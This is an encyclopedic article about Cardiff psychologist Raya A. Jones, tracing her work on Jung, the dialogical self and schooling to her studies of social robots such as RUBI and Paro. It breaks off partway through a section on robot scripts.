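# Raya A. Jones: from Jungian psychology to social robotics

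## Training and career at Cardiff University

Raya A. Jones is a psychologist who has made an academic career at Cardiff University in Wales. Jones has written about Carl Gustav Jung's psychology and about robots designed to keep people company, care for them or teach them, two subjects that are seldom combined. Through the 2000s Jones published mainly on Jung and on theories of how a person comes to have a self. By 2013 Jones had added robots to these interests.

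Engineers who build such robots draw heavily on psychologists' descriptions of how two people behave face to face and try to get the same effect from a machine, so their work is of interest to a specialist on the self. In *Relationalism through social robotics*, Jones (2013) called the growing concern with human-robot relationships a "nascent relational turn" and contrasted it with a shift within psychology in the 1990s, when many theorists began to treat the self as something that exists in relations with other people. In *Personhood and social robotics*, a book about how people and machines figure in the talk of roboticists, Jones (2015) argued that roboticists were unknowingly running into an old dispute that psychology had never settled, over whether the study of the mind is a science or something closer to an art.

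Jones also approached robots through Jungian psychology. *Archaic man meets a marvellous automaton* (Jones, 2017) starts from the premise that myths, legends and science fiction had filled people's imaginations with artificial humans long before anyone could build one, so people encounter real robots with images from these stories already in mind. Jung's psychology set out to explain recurring images of this kind.

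### Degrees, posts and offices

Jones received a PhD from Cardiff in 1996 and began working at the university in 1997, according to a profile on The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. The profile does not include the subject of the thesis or any earlier degree.

*The Child-school Interface* (Jones, 1995), published the year before the doctorate, hints at where Jones began. It reviews research on how a school's environment affects the way children learn and behave, and is written for parents, teachers and social workers as well as educational psychologists. The book treats the school as a single system, covering its physical setting and ethos, pupils' relationships with teachers and each other, and problems of adjustment. It is attributed to the Cardiff psychologist here because the author's name matches, and the subject fits with Jones's later lecturing in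 developmental psychology. It is unclear whether the thesis also dealt with schools.

The Conversation's profile lists "1997–present" beside the title of Reader, a British academic rank above senior lecturer and below professor, but 1997 is the year Jones started at Cardiff, and the promotions probably came after 2007. A readership in 1997 would have come only one year after the doctorate, and publishers' and booksellers' notes point to a later promotion. Routledge's note to *Jung, Psychology, Postmodernity* (2007), Jones's book on Jung and postmodern thought, describes Jones as a "social and developmental psychology lecturer", which is also the best available evidence of what Jones taught. The bookseller Karnac's undated note to the same book, presumably from some years later, gives the title as Senior Lecturer. Routledge's page for the 2015 robotics book describes Jones as a Reader. If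 Routledge wrote that description when the book appeared, Jones had reached the readership by about 2015, though publishers sometimes update such notes.

Jones also held office in the International Association for Jungian Studies, a scholarly society for research on Jung and his successors. The 2007 note lists Jones as a committee member. Karnac writes that Jones "has been" on the executive committee, which suggests that the term had ended by then. Leslie Gardner, who co-founded the association and its journal, co-edited a book with Jones, according to The Portobello Bookshop's listing.

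Jones's last well-supported title is Reader. It comes from a profile on The Conversation whose newest listed publication is from 2018, so the title holds for about that year. The World Economic Forum's *Raya A. Jones* page still gave the title in July 2026, but the page is undated and repeats The Conversation's research statement word for word, so it is weak evidence that Jones is still a Reader. The *International Journal of Social Robotics* accepted Jones's later paper, *Projective anthropomorphism as a dialogue with ourselves* (2022), in April 2021, and Cardiff's repository files it under the School of Social Sciences. Whether Jones is still a Reader in late 2026, has retired or holds an honorary post is unconfirmed.

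### Analytical psychology and archetypes

The research statement on those profiles describes Jones's past and continuing work as centred on "Jungian, dialogical and social constructionist approaches to self and identity". The Jungian part comes from analytical psychology, the school Jung founded after his break with Sigmund Freud. Jung trained as a doctor and in 1900 became an assistant at the Burghölzli, Zurich's university psychiatric hospital, according to the 2025 article *C. G. Jung’s Concept of “Manic Mood” From 1904*. His early work used word association tests, in which a person answers each word with the first one that comes to mind. An odd or slow reply may reveal a "complex", a cluster of emotionally charged ideas. Psychologists of the day could recognise this work as science, but found that much harder once Jung turned to religion and myth.

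Jung wanted a psychology of the whole psyche, unconscious as well as conscious. He held that the unconscious is expressed in symbols, above all in dreams, fantasies, myths and art, and that people who reflect on those symbols can become aware of states they could not previously put into words. In 1931 he complained that modern psychology had become a "psychology without the psyche" because it treated the mind as a mere product of biochemistry. Jones (2013), in *Jung’s “Psychology with the Psyche” and the Behavioral Sciences*, argues that Jung was trying to give a rational account of the enchantment that modern science had removed from the world. A reviewer in *Nature* in 1942 accused Jung of forsaking science for religion, but Jones replies that he was trying to explain religion scientifically.

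Jung used the word "archetype" for an inherited pattern that shapes such symbols. He had noticed similar motifs in his patients' dreams and in the myths of distant peoples. He reasoned that because human organs carry a long evolutionary history, the mind should have an inherited structure too. He considered an image archetypal if it recurred in the historical record in identical form and with the same meaning. People could consciously take such an image from a tradition, or it could arise spontaneously where no tradition could have carried it, and Jung allowed for any mixture of the two.

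Jungians still disagree about what an archetype is, partly because Jung changed his mind. Before Jones took up the question, the Jungian analyst George Hogenson had already recast archetypes as patterns of action, drawing on theoretical robotics and on the discovery of brain cells that respond both to doing an action and to seeing it done. In the 2017 paper, Jones sets that question aside and looks at the robots of legend and fiction and at the machines engineers make.

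Jones writes as a self-described "non-Jungian psychologist". In the 2013 paper on Jung, Jones criticizes how he moved from evidence to theory. Jung observed recurring motifs, explained them as archetypes, and then collected more motifs as confirmation. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must make predictions that could turn out false, and collecting more examples does not test a theory in this way. Jones also says that psychologists outside the Jungian circle cannot see what problem archetypes solve, and that to them the idea is "an answer to a question that nobody else is asking". Even so, Jones does not dismiss Jung, and proposes judging his ideas by who finds them helpful, for what purpose, and whether scientific method would serve that purpose any better. That is a fair test for psychotherapy, where a therapist needs a way to work with a patient's inner experience,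 but it leaves open whether archetypes exist, which might matter a great deal to someone who believes in them.

### Social constructionism

Social constructionists hold that selves, and the categories people use to sort each other, take shape in language and social practice. They ask when and in what institutions people began to use a word such as "personality", and what using it allowed them to do, rather than assuming that it names something that already existed in nature. A constructed category can still have real effects. A school that classes a child as maladjusted changes that child's life, even if the category is recent.

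In the 2013 paper on Jung, Jones asks this kind of question about psychology itself. The French historian of ideas Michel Foucault had argued that notions such as psyche, subjectivity and consciousness arose from the eighteenth century onwards, as ways of marking out the modern soul for study. Jones adds that the search for a universal structure of mind made most sense when Western people thought of the self as separate and self-contained. Jones also questions textbook histories, citing the psychologist Alan Costall, who went back to the early literature and found that the standard story, in which psychology moves from introspection through behaviourism to the cognitive revolution, is largely fiction. The story leaves out the psychoanalytic movement, and it survives because it passes on the discipline's values and sense of destiny.

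Jones makes a similar point about archetypes in the 2017 paper. Jung first abstracted regularities from his material and then explained them with the intellectual tools available to him, including the concept of evolution current in his day. A theorist with other tools would have produced a different concept.

This is hard to reconcile with Jung's view that the deepest patterns of the mind were part of human biology. Jones had worked on this tension in *Jung, Psychology, Postmodernity*, which examines how personal meaning arises in human activity and finds more contradictions than agreements between Jungian and postmodern thought.

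### The dialogical self

Theories of the dialogical self describe a person as several voices in conversation. The idea goes back to the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who held that human consciousness is dialogic by nature and that only an open-ended dialogue can express a human life adequately. From the early 1990s the psychotherapist Hubert Hermans and his colleagues built a psychological theory on this idea. In their account, the self consists of many "I-positions", each able to speak from its own point of view, and no single one is the real self. These positions keep shifting in relation to each other and to the voices of other people. Someone considering a job abroad might argue the matter as an ambitious professional, then as a parent, then against the remembered voice of a cautious father.

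The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, who also drew on Bakhtin, gave the idea a moral side. He argued that people cannot avoid living with ethical questions, so having a self involves taking a stand on what matters. The social psychologist Ivana Marková used the word dialogicality for the mental capacity to conceive, create and communicate about social reality in terms of oneself and others, and tied it to responsiveness and responsibility. In *What makes a robot ‘social’?*, Jones (2017) builds on this and provisionally defines dialogicality as taking a personal stance and having other people recognise it as one.

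A machine might produce all the right sentences and still fail the second half of that definition, if nobody takes it to be speaking for itself. People may also credit a machine with a stance it does not have. Jones holds that a robot would need dialogicality to be an authentic social agent, and that robots have so far entered the space of dialogue between people only "in human imagination".

### Social robotics

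Social robotics is the branch of engineering that builds robots to interact with people. It overlaps with human-robot interaction (HRI), the wider field that studies and designs interactions between people and robots. Researchers have worked on HRI systematically since at least the 1990s, and the field's first annual conference took place in Salt Lake City in March 2006. Social robots were marginal at that stage, and a 2007 review by Michael Goodrich and Alan Schultz that helped to set the field's agenda contained only one sentence about them. By 2010 the organisers of the Osaka conference were looking ahead to robots as co-workers, maids and friends.

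Jones distinguishes social robots from other machines by their task. A rescue robot and its operator work together on an external task, such as finding survivors, whereas a companion robot's task is the interaction itself. A typical example is Paro, a furry robot seal from Japan. It moves its head and legs, makes the sounds of a baby harp seal and adjusts to the person holding it. Its makers offer it to hospitals and care homes where live animals would be impractical.

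Jones defines a social robot as a physically embodied intelligent system that enters people's social spaces, at home or in the community. This excludes search engines and automated telephone systems, which have no body. Whether a robot enters a social space depends on how people experience it, so a robot nurse may enter a patient's social space while a robot surgeon or janitor in the same hospital does not. Jones admits that this distinction is hard to maintain. Robot vacuum cleaners are labour-saving appliances and should not qualify, yet researchers who studied their introduction into American households found owners giving them names, genders and personalities.

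A social robot does not have to look human or act on its own either. Some resemble animals, some are plainly machines, and a hidden technician may control every movement. Designers also disagree about how much internal processing a social robot needs. Some draw on biology and try to reproduce human social abilities within the robot. Kismet's designers, for example, wanted it to learn facial expressions through simple imitation games with a person. Others try only to make the robot appear to have intentions, and the roboticist Brian Duffy argued that people will in effect perceive a mind if "the fake is good enough". How robots should look also remains unsettled. Robohub's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) describes University of Glasgow research suggesting that animal-like or anime-style faces and voices could give companion robots the most emotional appeal.

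In 2003 the roboticist Terrence Fong and colleagues listed open questions in the field, including what minimal criteria a robot must meet to be called social. Jones judged in 2017 that this question was still open.

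## Work on Jung, narrative, the dialogical self and education

### Affordances in conversation

In *Direct Perception and Symbol Forming in Positioning* (1999), Jones used a theory of perception to try to solve a problem in positioning theory, an account of the self developed by the philosopher Rom Harré and others. Harré held that people acquire selves in conversation, because each remark offers the listener a position to accept or refuse. For example, a doctor who tells someone to lose weight casts that person as a patient, who can accept the role or object. The problem was that the theory did not explain how two people physically talking in a room come to occupy "positions" in a purely conceptual space between them.

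That theory came from the American psychologist James Gibson, who coined the word affordance for an action that an environment makes possible for a given creature. A heavy land animal can walk on firm ground but not on water, though water will support a water bug. Gibson argued that animals perceive affordances directly, without inner processing of information, and that an affordance stays the same whatever the animal wants. By the late 1980s, psychologists sympathetic to Gibson were complaining that he had neglected culture and language. One of them, Harry Heft, wrote about the fork as something to eat with, and Jones used chopsticks in the same way, since two thin sticks become cutlery only where people customarily eat with them.

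Jones then extended the concept of affordances from things to words and gestures. An indexical affordance lies in what an utterance, gesture or image refers to, and it shapes what the hearer can do next. A symbolic affordance shapes how the hearer can relate to other people. For example, if a guest remarks that the room is cold, the remark's indexical affordance is that it draws the host's attention to the temperature and makes closing the window an obvious response. Its symbolic affordance is that it casts the host as responsible for the guest's comfort. Jones later applied both concepts to children's play with a robot.

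One host may hear that remark as a simple request and another as a reproach. Gibson's affordances cannot account for the difference, because they are the same for everyone with the same kind of body. Jones proposed that hearers attend selectively, and that the position they pick up on reflects changes already under way in their own experience. Jones used Jung's idea of psychological value to describe what guides the selection, meaning how strongly something affects a person and whether the feeling is good or bad.

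### *Jung, Psychology, Postmodernity*

Jones compared Jung with postmodern psychology at greater length in the 2007 book. Since the 1980s, postmodern psychologists have treated the self as something people make in language and relationships. The first of the book's five chapters concerns Jung's relevance, and the second compares the symbolic with the dialogic. Jung looked for personal meaning in symbols, whereas postmodern psychologists look for it in the positions people take in conversation and the stories they tell about their lives. If a man dreams of a flooded house after his divorce, a Jungian might look for floods in mythology and consider what his unconscious is expressing. A narrative psychologist would be more interested in how he tells the dream, to whom, and where it fits in his story of the marriage.

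The third chapter is about myth and narrative. Jung treated recurring myths as evidence of a psyche that all humans share, whereas narrative psychologists study stories mainly as a way for individuals to make sense of their own lives.

In the fourth chapter Jones compares two models of the mind, the dialogical self and Jung's "dynamical psyche". Both divide the person into parts that answer each other. In dialogical self theory, these inner voices form in real and imagined exchanges with other people, whereas Jung attributed them to an unconscious common to the whole species. Jung thought the unconscious compensates for a one-sided conscious attitude, and he described dealing with it as "exactly as if a dialogue were taking place" between two people with equal rights. Smythe (2013), in *The Dialogical Jung*, finds a dialogical approach in Jung's work from the outset, in both his therapy and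 his theory of archetypes. Jones is more sceptical, and in the 2007 book coined the phrase "fugitive dialogical" for Jung's habit of denying that dialogue is taking place even when his own account shows it.

The book ends with an evaluation of "psychic energy". Freud used "libido" for sexual desire, but after 1912 Jung separated the term from sex. In 1921 he defined psychic energy as the intensity of a psychic process, or its psychological value, which is the idea Jones had used in 1999. According to Jones, postmodern psychology has no direct counterpart to it. This is a real gap, since a theorist of positioning can list the roles open to a woman arguing with her father but will struggle to explain why one of them makes her cry. Jung's concept may not fill it, though. He held that psychic energy can be seen in its effects, and if her tears are the only sign that the argument had a high value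 for her, that value does not explain them.

Cardiff's record of the book gives 31 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. That is a modest number for a book published in 2007, though Scopus covers books less well than journal articles.

### Schools, imagination and the edited books

Jones's interest in how surroundings shape people goes back to the work on schools. Cassell published *The Child-school Interface* in 1995 in its series "Children, teachers, and learning". Jones put the school environment first and the individual child and "problems of adjustment" near the end. By then, the reader has already met many possible causes of those problems outside the child.

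By 2003 Jones was writing about the language professionals use for difficult behaviour. Special schools in Britain had once used medical terms such as "diagnosis" and "treatment". From the mid-1970s social scientists began to describe the same difficulties as temporary and dependent on context, and their severity as a matter of judgement. Jones argued that such wording affects what people think they can do about a problem and who they think is responsible for it. Saying that a boy "has" a disorder implies that he needs treatment, while saying that he misbehaves in only one classroom suggests that the teacher could change how that classroom works.

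Jones's interests in education and Jung came together in *Education and Imagination* (2008), the first of at least six essay collections that Jones edited or co-edited. Jones edited it with Austin Clarkson, Susan Congram and Nick Stratton, according to Cardiff University's *Browse by All Cardiff Authors*. The contributors apply Jungian ideas in educational settings, and the book presents creative imagination as a necessary part of learning at every age. The editors called their introduction "a debt to Jung".

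Two more collections followed around 2010. Jones and the Jungian analyst Murray Stein edited *Cultures and Identities in Transition*, which relates personal and cultural identity to Jung's own identity. Jones alone edited *Body, Mind and Healing After Jung*, in which clinicians and scholars discuss subjects including trauma survivors, eating disorders in Japan, a Sami healer's diagnosis and therapies based on touch. Jones's chapter concerns the image of the child in theories of how bodily experience gives rise to a point of view. The analyst Jean Knox praised the book's theme of a mind that emerges from biology, relationships and culture, but Routledge published that comment to promote the book, so it carries less weight than an independent review.

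In *Jungian and Dialogical Self Perspectives* (2011), which Jones edited with Masayoshi Morioka, an international group of scholars and therapists took up the comparison from the fourth chapter of the 2007 book. Jones alone edited *Jung and the Question of Science* (2014), about the long argument over whether analytical psychology is a science and Jung's own mixed feelings about it. Jones and Leslie Gardner edited *Narratives of Individuation* (2019), whose 12 essays, according to Karnac, connect Jungian and narrative approaches to self-understanding.

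### Jung and "Miss X"

Individuation was Jung's word for becoming a whole person by integrating the conscious and unconscious parts of the personality. One of his examples was an American woman he called Miss X. He discussed her paintings in a study published in English in 1940 and heavily revised in 1950. Jones wrote two papers about this study. *Dialogicality and Culture of Psychology in a Study of Individuation* (2020) examines how Jung and his patient arrived at the meaning of the paintings, and *The snake in the mandala* (2020) also compares Jung's two versions.

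Miss X came to Zurich in 1928, aged 55, to study under Jung. She felt stuck and blamed her distant relationship with her late mother. On the way she visited Denmark, her mother's homeland, and began to paint for the first time. The day before meeting Jung, she painted a fantasy of herself trapped in rock on a beach until Jung, as a medieval sorcerer, freed her with a touch of his wand. He encouraged her to continue. In the second picture the woman became a sphere with a flash of lightning beside it. Over the next few pictures the sphere turned into a mandala, a circular design that Jung regarded as a symbol of the whole self.

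Jung later found similar images in books on alchemy, which he said neither of them had known in 1928. He concluded that her unconscious had created the pictures and took them as evidence for a "collective unconscious", a part of the mind that all humans inherit.

Jones doubts that the pictures were so spontaneous. Miss X had studied psychology for nine years and knew Jung's work. When he asked about a silver band around the sphere in her third picture, she identified it with Mercury and with the animus, Jung's term for the masculine side of a woman's psyche. Jung noted that she was paraphrasing one of his papers. For the ninth picture she chose four of the 64 hexagrams in the *I Ching*, a Chinese book of divination that fascinated Jung at the time. Jung read the four as describing a personality that grows and becomes differentiated. To Jones, this looks like a story of individuation written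 for Jung to read.

Jones also questions the parallels with alchemy. Snakes and the number 12 are such common motifs that finding one in two places does not show that it means the same thing in both. Jung's choice of parallels could also be arbitrary. Miss X dreamed of a tree and painted a plant, and Jung then discussed the laurel because another patient had dreamed of one. His attitude to the large black snake in her fourth picture softened between the two versions, although his basic understanding of its significance stayed the same. In 1940 he called it a devil, and in 1950 he gave it a healing function and associated it with knowledge.

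Their disagreement over the fifth picture shows how positioning worked. The picture contains four spirals, which Miss X interpreted as the four functions of consciousness in Jung's theory: thinking, feeling, sensation and intuition. Jung rejected this as book learning and offered another explanation, which he said was independent of her conscious reflection. Jones points out that Miss X was presenting herself as a good student while Jung cast her as a woman led astray by too much study. She had to accept his view of her to remain a good student.

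Jones regards Jung's whole study of Miss X as an example of the fugitive dialogical. Jung insisted that individuation was a universal process, yet he would not interpret the later paintings she left him because they came without her comments. If the symbols had universal meanings, he should have been able to interpret them without those comments.

Even so, Jones considers Miss X's development authentic and does not think that Miss X fooled Jung. In Jones's view, the two of them created the meaning of that development together, and people can change how they experience themselves by finding new words for that experience. The evidence against Jung's claim of spontaneity is strong, since most of it comes from his own text. There is weaker evidence that Miss X changed, because Jung never said whether the painting helped her, as the scholar Michael Palmer has complained, and Jones has to rely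 on Jung's account of their conversations.

Miss X's real name was Kristine Mann. She was a doctor who had opened one of the first Jungian practices in the United States in 1921, seven years before the analysis, so it is even harder to see her as a naive source of ancient symbols. In 1936 she and two friends founded the Analytical Psychology Club of New York. Some of her later mandalas are shown floating over Manhattan, and Jones finds more of Mann's own voice in these local details than in the symbols she shared with Jung.

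### Archetype as sign and symbol

Jung distinguished strictly between signs, which stand for something known, and symbols, which are the best available expression of something not yet understood. Jones (2023) argues in *Dialectics of Sign and Symbol and the Utterance of Archetype Theory* that the word "archetype" is used as both. Analysts use it as a sign when they name a pattern they have learned to recognise in dreams and myths. Jung also used it as a symbol for something nobody can observe, because he held that the archetype itself has no image and that people meet only its varied expressions. Jones suggests that the long debate over archetypes is largely an attempt to cope with this double use.

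Archetypes are difficult to sort into kinds. In 1912 Jung linked images of rebirth to the mother. In a 1939 talk he interpreted a legend about Khidr, an immortal figure in Middle Eastern tradition, as an expression of individuation, although it too was about rebirth. Jung saw no inconsistency because he thought archetypes naturally blend into one another. But this leaves no rule for deciding which archetype a story expresses. Jones compares the task to following road signs in a foreign alphabet, since people can find a given archetype only if they have already learned to read Jung's language.

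Jones points out that experiments can neither confirm nor refute Jung's claim that archetypes are inherited, and some Jungians have given it up. In 2012, Christian Roesler warned fellow Jungians that they had to stop arguing for genetic transmission if they wanted to be taken seriously. In 2019, support came from two psychologists outside the field, Vaughn Becker and Steven Neuberg, who reworked archetypes using evolutionary, developmental and cognitive psychology. Twelve non-Jungian psychologists wrote commentaries. They liked the new model but questioned whether it needed Jung. One group called his theory "fundamentally broken". Another commentator, Clark Barrett, asked whether archetypes are psychologically real, whether they form a distinct class, and whether they matter for understanding the mind.

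Jones answers that archetypes are as real as attitudes or personality traits, since psychologists abstract all of these from what people do and then talk about them as things inside people. The reply fits Jones's social constructionism, but it leaves a difference between archetypes and traits. A psychologist can measure a trait, use it to predict behaviour and find the prediction wrong, whereas Jones accepts that Jung's hypothesis cannot be tested in this way.

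Jones prefers to look for the archetypal in typical human experiences. A visitor to Notre-Dame in Paris may feel both small and sheltered, like a child, though not every visitor will. Jones suggests that this experience briefly falls into a pattern that does not exist apart from it. This differs from saying that the building triggers an inherited mother archetype.

Jones returns here to Gibson's affordances. Water does not support a human body, so people everywhere learn that they cannot walk on it, and the Gospel story of Jesus doing so depends on that limit for its force. Jones could find no other legend of walking on water, but stories of impossible feats are common in mythology and comic books. On this view, the awareness of what a human body cannot do recurs across cultures, but they express it through different images and value it for different reasons.

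Jones thinks psychologists should keep the word "archetype" only if it helps them understand something their other concepts do not. The analyst Thomas Singer's explanation of group conflict fails that test. In 2006 Singer proposed that "archetypal defences" take over a group when its emotions run high, with examples ranging from a flag of the American Revolution to conflict in the Middle East. Jones objects that individuals rather than groups feel defensive, and that the social psychologist Henri Tajfel's social identity theory already explains why people feel defensive about their groups, with extensive experimental evidence. Archetype theory might still help describe how people in very different times and places have expressed what it is like to live in a world divided into "us" and "them".

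## The turn to robots and personhood, 2013–2017

### From relational selves to relational robots

Jones's 2013 paper *Relationalism through social robotics* connects the earlier work on the self with the later work on machines. In it, Jones compared psychology's turn to the relational self in the 1990s with a change under way in robotics. In 1999 the computer scientist Kerstin Dautenhahn had defined social robots by their abilities, such as recognising and learning from each other, which engineers could in principle build in. Ten years later the roboticist Frank Hegel and colleagues defined them by how people regard them. In their definition, a social robot is a robot plus a "social interface", meaning all the attributes that lead an observer to judge it a partner in interaction.

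Jones argued that roboticists who described relationships between people and robots were reproducing psychology's dominant model of the self, which Jones labelled "I-You-Me". Roughly, I act, you respond, and your response gives me a picture of myself. The model emphasises what passes between people over what goes on within them, and Jones found the same bias in social constructionism. If a widow talks to a robot seal every evening, an observer can count how often she strokes it and it chirps, but cannot tell from the counts whether she feels comforted or foolish. Jones did not want psychologists to go back to studying individuals in isolation, and suggested that "ecological relationalism" might make up for the limitations of both approaches. The label recalls Gibson's ecological approach to perception, which describes a creature and its surroundings together.

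Jones is not known to have explained why she turned to robots. In her profile at The Conversation, she calls her older work "past and ongoing", so robots did not replace it. According to the author note to her 2022 paper on projective anthropomorphism, she took up social robotics "more recently" than theories of the self. She came closest to giving a reason in 2017, when she wrote that roboticists and the social scientists who study technology both understate how psychologically complex human action is.

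### *Personhood and Social Robotics*

Routledge published Jones's *Personhood and Social Robotics* in November 2015, but the imprint is dated 2016, and her own papers cite it under both years. Its main idea is that the word "robot" refers both to a machine and to what Jones calls a semiotic object, a robot that exists in talk and carries meanings nobody could work out from the machine's technical properties. A care-home manager thinking of buying a robot seal has to consider its sensors and price, but she also brings to the decision whatever she has picked up about robots from films.

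Roboticists add to these meanings when they write about their work. In 2009, for example, two contributors to the *International Journal of Social Robotics* wrote that a patient's relationship with a care robot involves trust that can build love and friendship. Jones points out that they were writing about the robot as one writes about a friend, who might love and trust the patient in return. This differs from trusting a kettle to switch itself off or being fond of an old car, and it credits the robot with abilities that the actual robots in laboratories lack.

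Jones has since summarised this "semiotic robot hypothesis" in two ways. In the 2017 paper on archaic man, she wrote that ways of talking come first and become fixed as core motifs such as the humanoid robot. In 2022 she wrote that the motif lasts because it meets some deep human need. The earlier summary is social constructionist, and the later one is much closer to Jung. Both could be right, since habits of speech might produce an image that then lasts because it meets a need. A historian could look for evidence of the habits in old texts, but evidence of the need would have to come from psychology.

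The first two of the book's ten chapters are "Problematizing Personhood Differently" and "Means to Meaning", followed by the chapter on the semiotic robot. The fourth is "The Relationship Machine", a phrase Jones later used for the robot seal Paro. The fifth, "Voices in the Field", distinguishes the pragmatic engineer, the technocentric visionary and the inquisitive scientist, and the sixth covers the debate over robot nannies. The seventh and eighth are "Subversions of Subjectivity" and "Chronotope Shifts in the Uncanny Valley". Chronotope is Bakhtin's word for the way a story ties time to place, and the uncanny valley is the roboticist Masahiro Mori's name for the unease people feel at almost-human figures. The last two chapters are "Narrativity of the Act and the New Ontology" and "Futures in the Present Tense".

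Jones sets aside disputes about terminology and tries to avoid what the publisher calls the ritual of pitching theories against each other. In her view, roboticists tend to reduce social interaction to its mechanics, such as taking turns in conversation or returning a smile.

Routledge hoped to reach roboticists as well as psychologists and students of the media, but the book seems to have attracted little attention. No published review is known, and Cardiff's record of the book gives six citations in Scopus, against 31 for the 2007 book on Jung. Cardiff nevertheless submitted it to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research. The university entered it under Sociology and did not mark it as interdisciplinary, which is odd for a psychologist's book about engineering. The assessors do not publish grades for individual works, so the book's grade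 is not known.

### Rival answers to "What makes a robot 'social'?"

Jones made the argument easier to test in *What makes a robot 'social'?* (2017), published in *Social Studies of Science*, a leading journal of science and technology studies. Researchers in this field observe how scientists and engineers work. Many draw on actor-network theory, associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour, which defines an actor as anything that makes a difference to a course of action. Latour's example is the speed bump, or "sleeping policeman", which enforces a speed limit but does not resemble a person. Jones disagrees with these researchers and also with roboticists, who instead call machines agents because they hope to build machines that resemble people.

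Dautenhahn treats being social as a set of skills. She draws on the hypothesis that humans and some other animals evolved complex minds to cope with complex social lives. Jones accepts that human sociability has a biological basis, but replies that not everything a creature does with a social capacity is social. In 2011 Peter Dominey and Felix Warneken built "Cooperator", a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper that took turns with a person at placing the pieces of a wooden puzzle. They presented this as proof that engineers can put shared intentions into algorithms. Their critics objected that Dominey and Warneken had explained what makes cooperation possible but not what makes an act social.

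Other researchers look to people's reactions. In an Austrian café, Ilona Straub studied an android copy of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. When a hidden operator fully controlled it, visitors treated it as someone with its own identity and seemed to forget that a person might be operating it. Jones accepts that such tests help engineers who want to know how people would respond to a more advanced machine. Social scientists have more reason to worry, because the visitors were really interacting with another human being.

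A third group looks at the whole interaction. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead described a social act as "a dynamic whole", no part of which makes sense by itself. Jones sympathises most with this view, but agrees with Charles Taylor that Mead's behaviourism left out the "I", the person who knows they are taking part.

Jones concludes that a robot will be truly social only when it "autonomously and inescapably partakes in dialogical action". She uses "dialogical action" in Taylor's sense, to mean the process through which someone becomes an "I" with a position among other people, which takes more than taking turns to speak. The word "autonomously" rules out the android in the café. Jones does not explain "inescapably", but it probably comes from Taylor's claim that people cannot avoid ethical questions. A man who says nothing when his sister asks for an apology has still answered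 her, whereas a robot may be silent only because its microphone has failed.

### Greg, RUBI and the toy pizza

To test this criterion, Jones reinterpreted a scene that Alač, Movellan and Tanaka (2011) had described in *When a robot is social* as evidence that a robot's social character extends beyond its body and programming. The scene took place at a University of California, San Diego preschool where roboticists were developing RUBI, a plump robot about three feet tall, dressed in yellow cloth, with a head, two arms and a touch screen. A sensor in RUBI's right hand could identify toys, and when a child handed one over, the robot was supposed to thank the child and show a picture of the toy on its screen.

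The children had done badly at this game the week before. On the day of the scene, RUBI's batteries were too weak to run its computers, so the lead researcher and a teacher sat down to practise it with two small girls and some toy food. RUBI stood switched off behind the researcher.

Greg, who had just turned two, came in and looked at the robot. He put his hands on a toy pizza that the teacher was holding, and she asked whether he wanted it. He let go and looked at RUBI again. The teacher passed the pizza to the researcher. Greg took it from him, ignored the teacher's request to say thank you, and stepped towards the robot. The researcher followed Greg's gaze, leaned over and waved RUBI's hand. Greg gave RUBI the pizza, and the researcher said "Thank you!" in a high-pitched voice. For the rest of the session, the researcher moved the robot while all three children put toys in its hand.

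Alač and colleagues hold that RUBI turned from a broken object into an actor in the game. They mean this literally, because the robot's body moved and a voice spoke for it. They ask whether the one talking was the researcher, the robot, or Greg, whose movements had prompted everything the researcher did. They conclude that the agency was spread across people and machine.

They also anticipated the objection that RUBI was simply a puppet. Greg had met the robot when it was working, and those meetings shaped how he approached it. Unlike puppeteers, who plan their performances and may work in full view, these roboticists normally hid behind a one-way screen, and the researcher had not planned to move RUBI's hand that day. They added that calling the scene manipulation would treat the children as passive, when Greg had drawn everyone's attention to the robot.

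Jones agrees that Greg changed the scene, but she sees RUBI as a prop that people were using. The pretence did not make RUBI a social being, she argues, any more than it made the pizza real. Adults often speak for dolls when they play with small children, but the voice is still the adult's. Jones also suggests that the scene was partly a struggle for power. Greg seized a toy that interested the adults, the researcher took charge of the robot that interested Greg, and the teacher kept announcing what Greg wanted. Greg could resist, as he did when he took his hand off the pizza, but RUBI could not.

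The struggle for power is the weakest part of this reading. Jones worked from a published transcript and admits that it is hard to know what was going on without hearing the voices or seeing whether Greg was smiling. She also has the teacher thanking Greg first, whereas Alač and colleagues describe the teacher as following the researcher. But her point about the voice still holds, since every word came from a person.

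A second session at the preschool fits both readings. The researcher sat between two smaller robots and pretended to read a children's book. A hidden operator could make one robot move and giggle, while the other stayed still. The children pointed excitedly at the robots, but the researcher would not respond. They gradually lost interest and left the room. Alač and colleagues conclude that a robot needs people's involvement to have a social character. Jones could reply that children lose interest in a prop when nobody will play with them. The session does not show that the robots would have failed to hold the children's attention by themselves, because the researcher's behaviour taught the children to ignore them. The roboticists found the session so uncomfortable that they took a long time to go back.

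The sociologist Pfadenhauer (2016) also takes an approach close to Jones's. She asks what people do with robots when they make them part of their activities, rather than what robots supposedly do.

### What the affordances explain

Jones grants that RUBI affected the children, since it invited interactions that would not otherwise have taken place. To defend the word "prop", she has to explain this effect without calling the robot a social agent, and she does so using affordances, the subject of her 1999 paper.

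RUBI's movable hand afforded waving for anyone with a working arm, an affordance in Gibson's original sense. The robot also afforded make-believe, as dolls and puppets do wherever people customarily play with them. The psychologist Alan Costall calls these conventional uses "canonical affordances". The toy pizza had an indexical affordance because it could stand for food, as the teacher had just explained to the girls by telling them it only looked like a pizza. The game also had symbolic affordances because it cast each player as a giver or a taker and as polite or rude.

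These affordances were there all morning, so they cannot explain why the game began when it did. The researcher waved RUBI's hand because Greg had looked at the robot. The wave gave Greg an opportunity to hand over the pizza, and his gift invited a thank-you. Jones calls affordances of this kind self-creating, because each action opens the way for another. The game needed RUBI and the pizza, but in her account the people's actions made dialogue possible.

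The analysis works well for a robot with a flat battery. If RUBI had been running and had thanked Greg by itself, its reply would also have given him something to respond to, and Jones would need another reason to leave it out of the dialogue. She has one for RUBI, because a human operator was behind its performances even when it was switched on. That reason does not apply to an autonomous robot, and Jones accepts that such a robot's ability to respond matters.

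### Testing the dialogue criterion

In 2014 Martin Meister tried to bring social robotics closer to sociology. He thought that a social robot needs internal "frames" and "scripts". A script is a stored outline of how a situation usually goes. A robot waiter with a restaurant script would predict that a customer who has sat down wants a menu. Scripts would let a robot identify people's intentions and plan its own actions. Alač objected that this view makes it hard to see how what people actually do with robots is sensible, and Jones agreed. RUBI drew children and adults into a meaningful game without such scripts.

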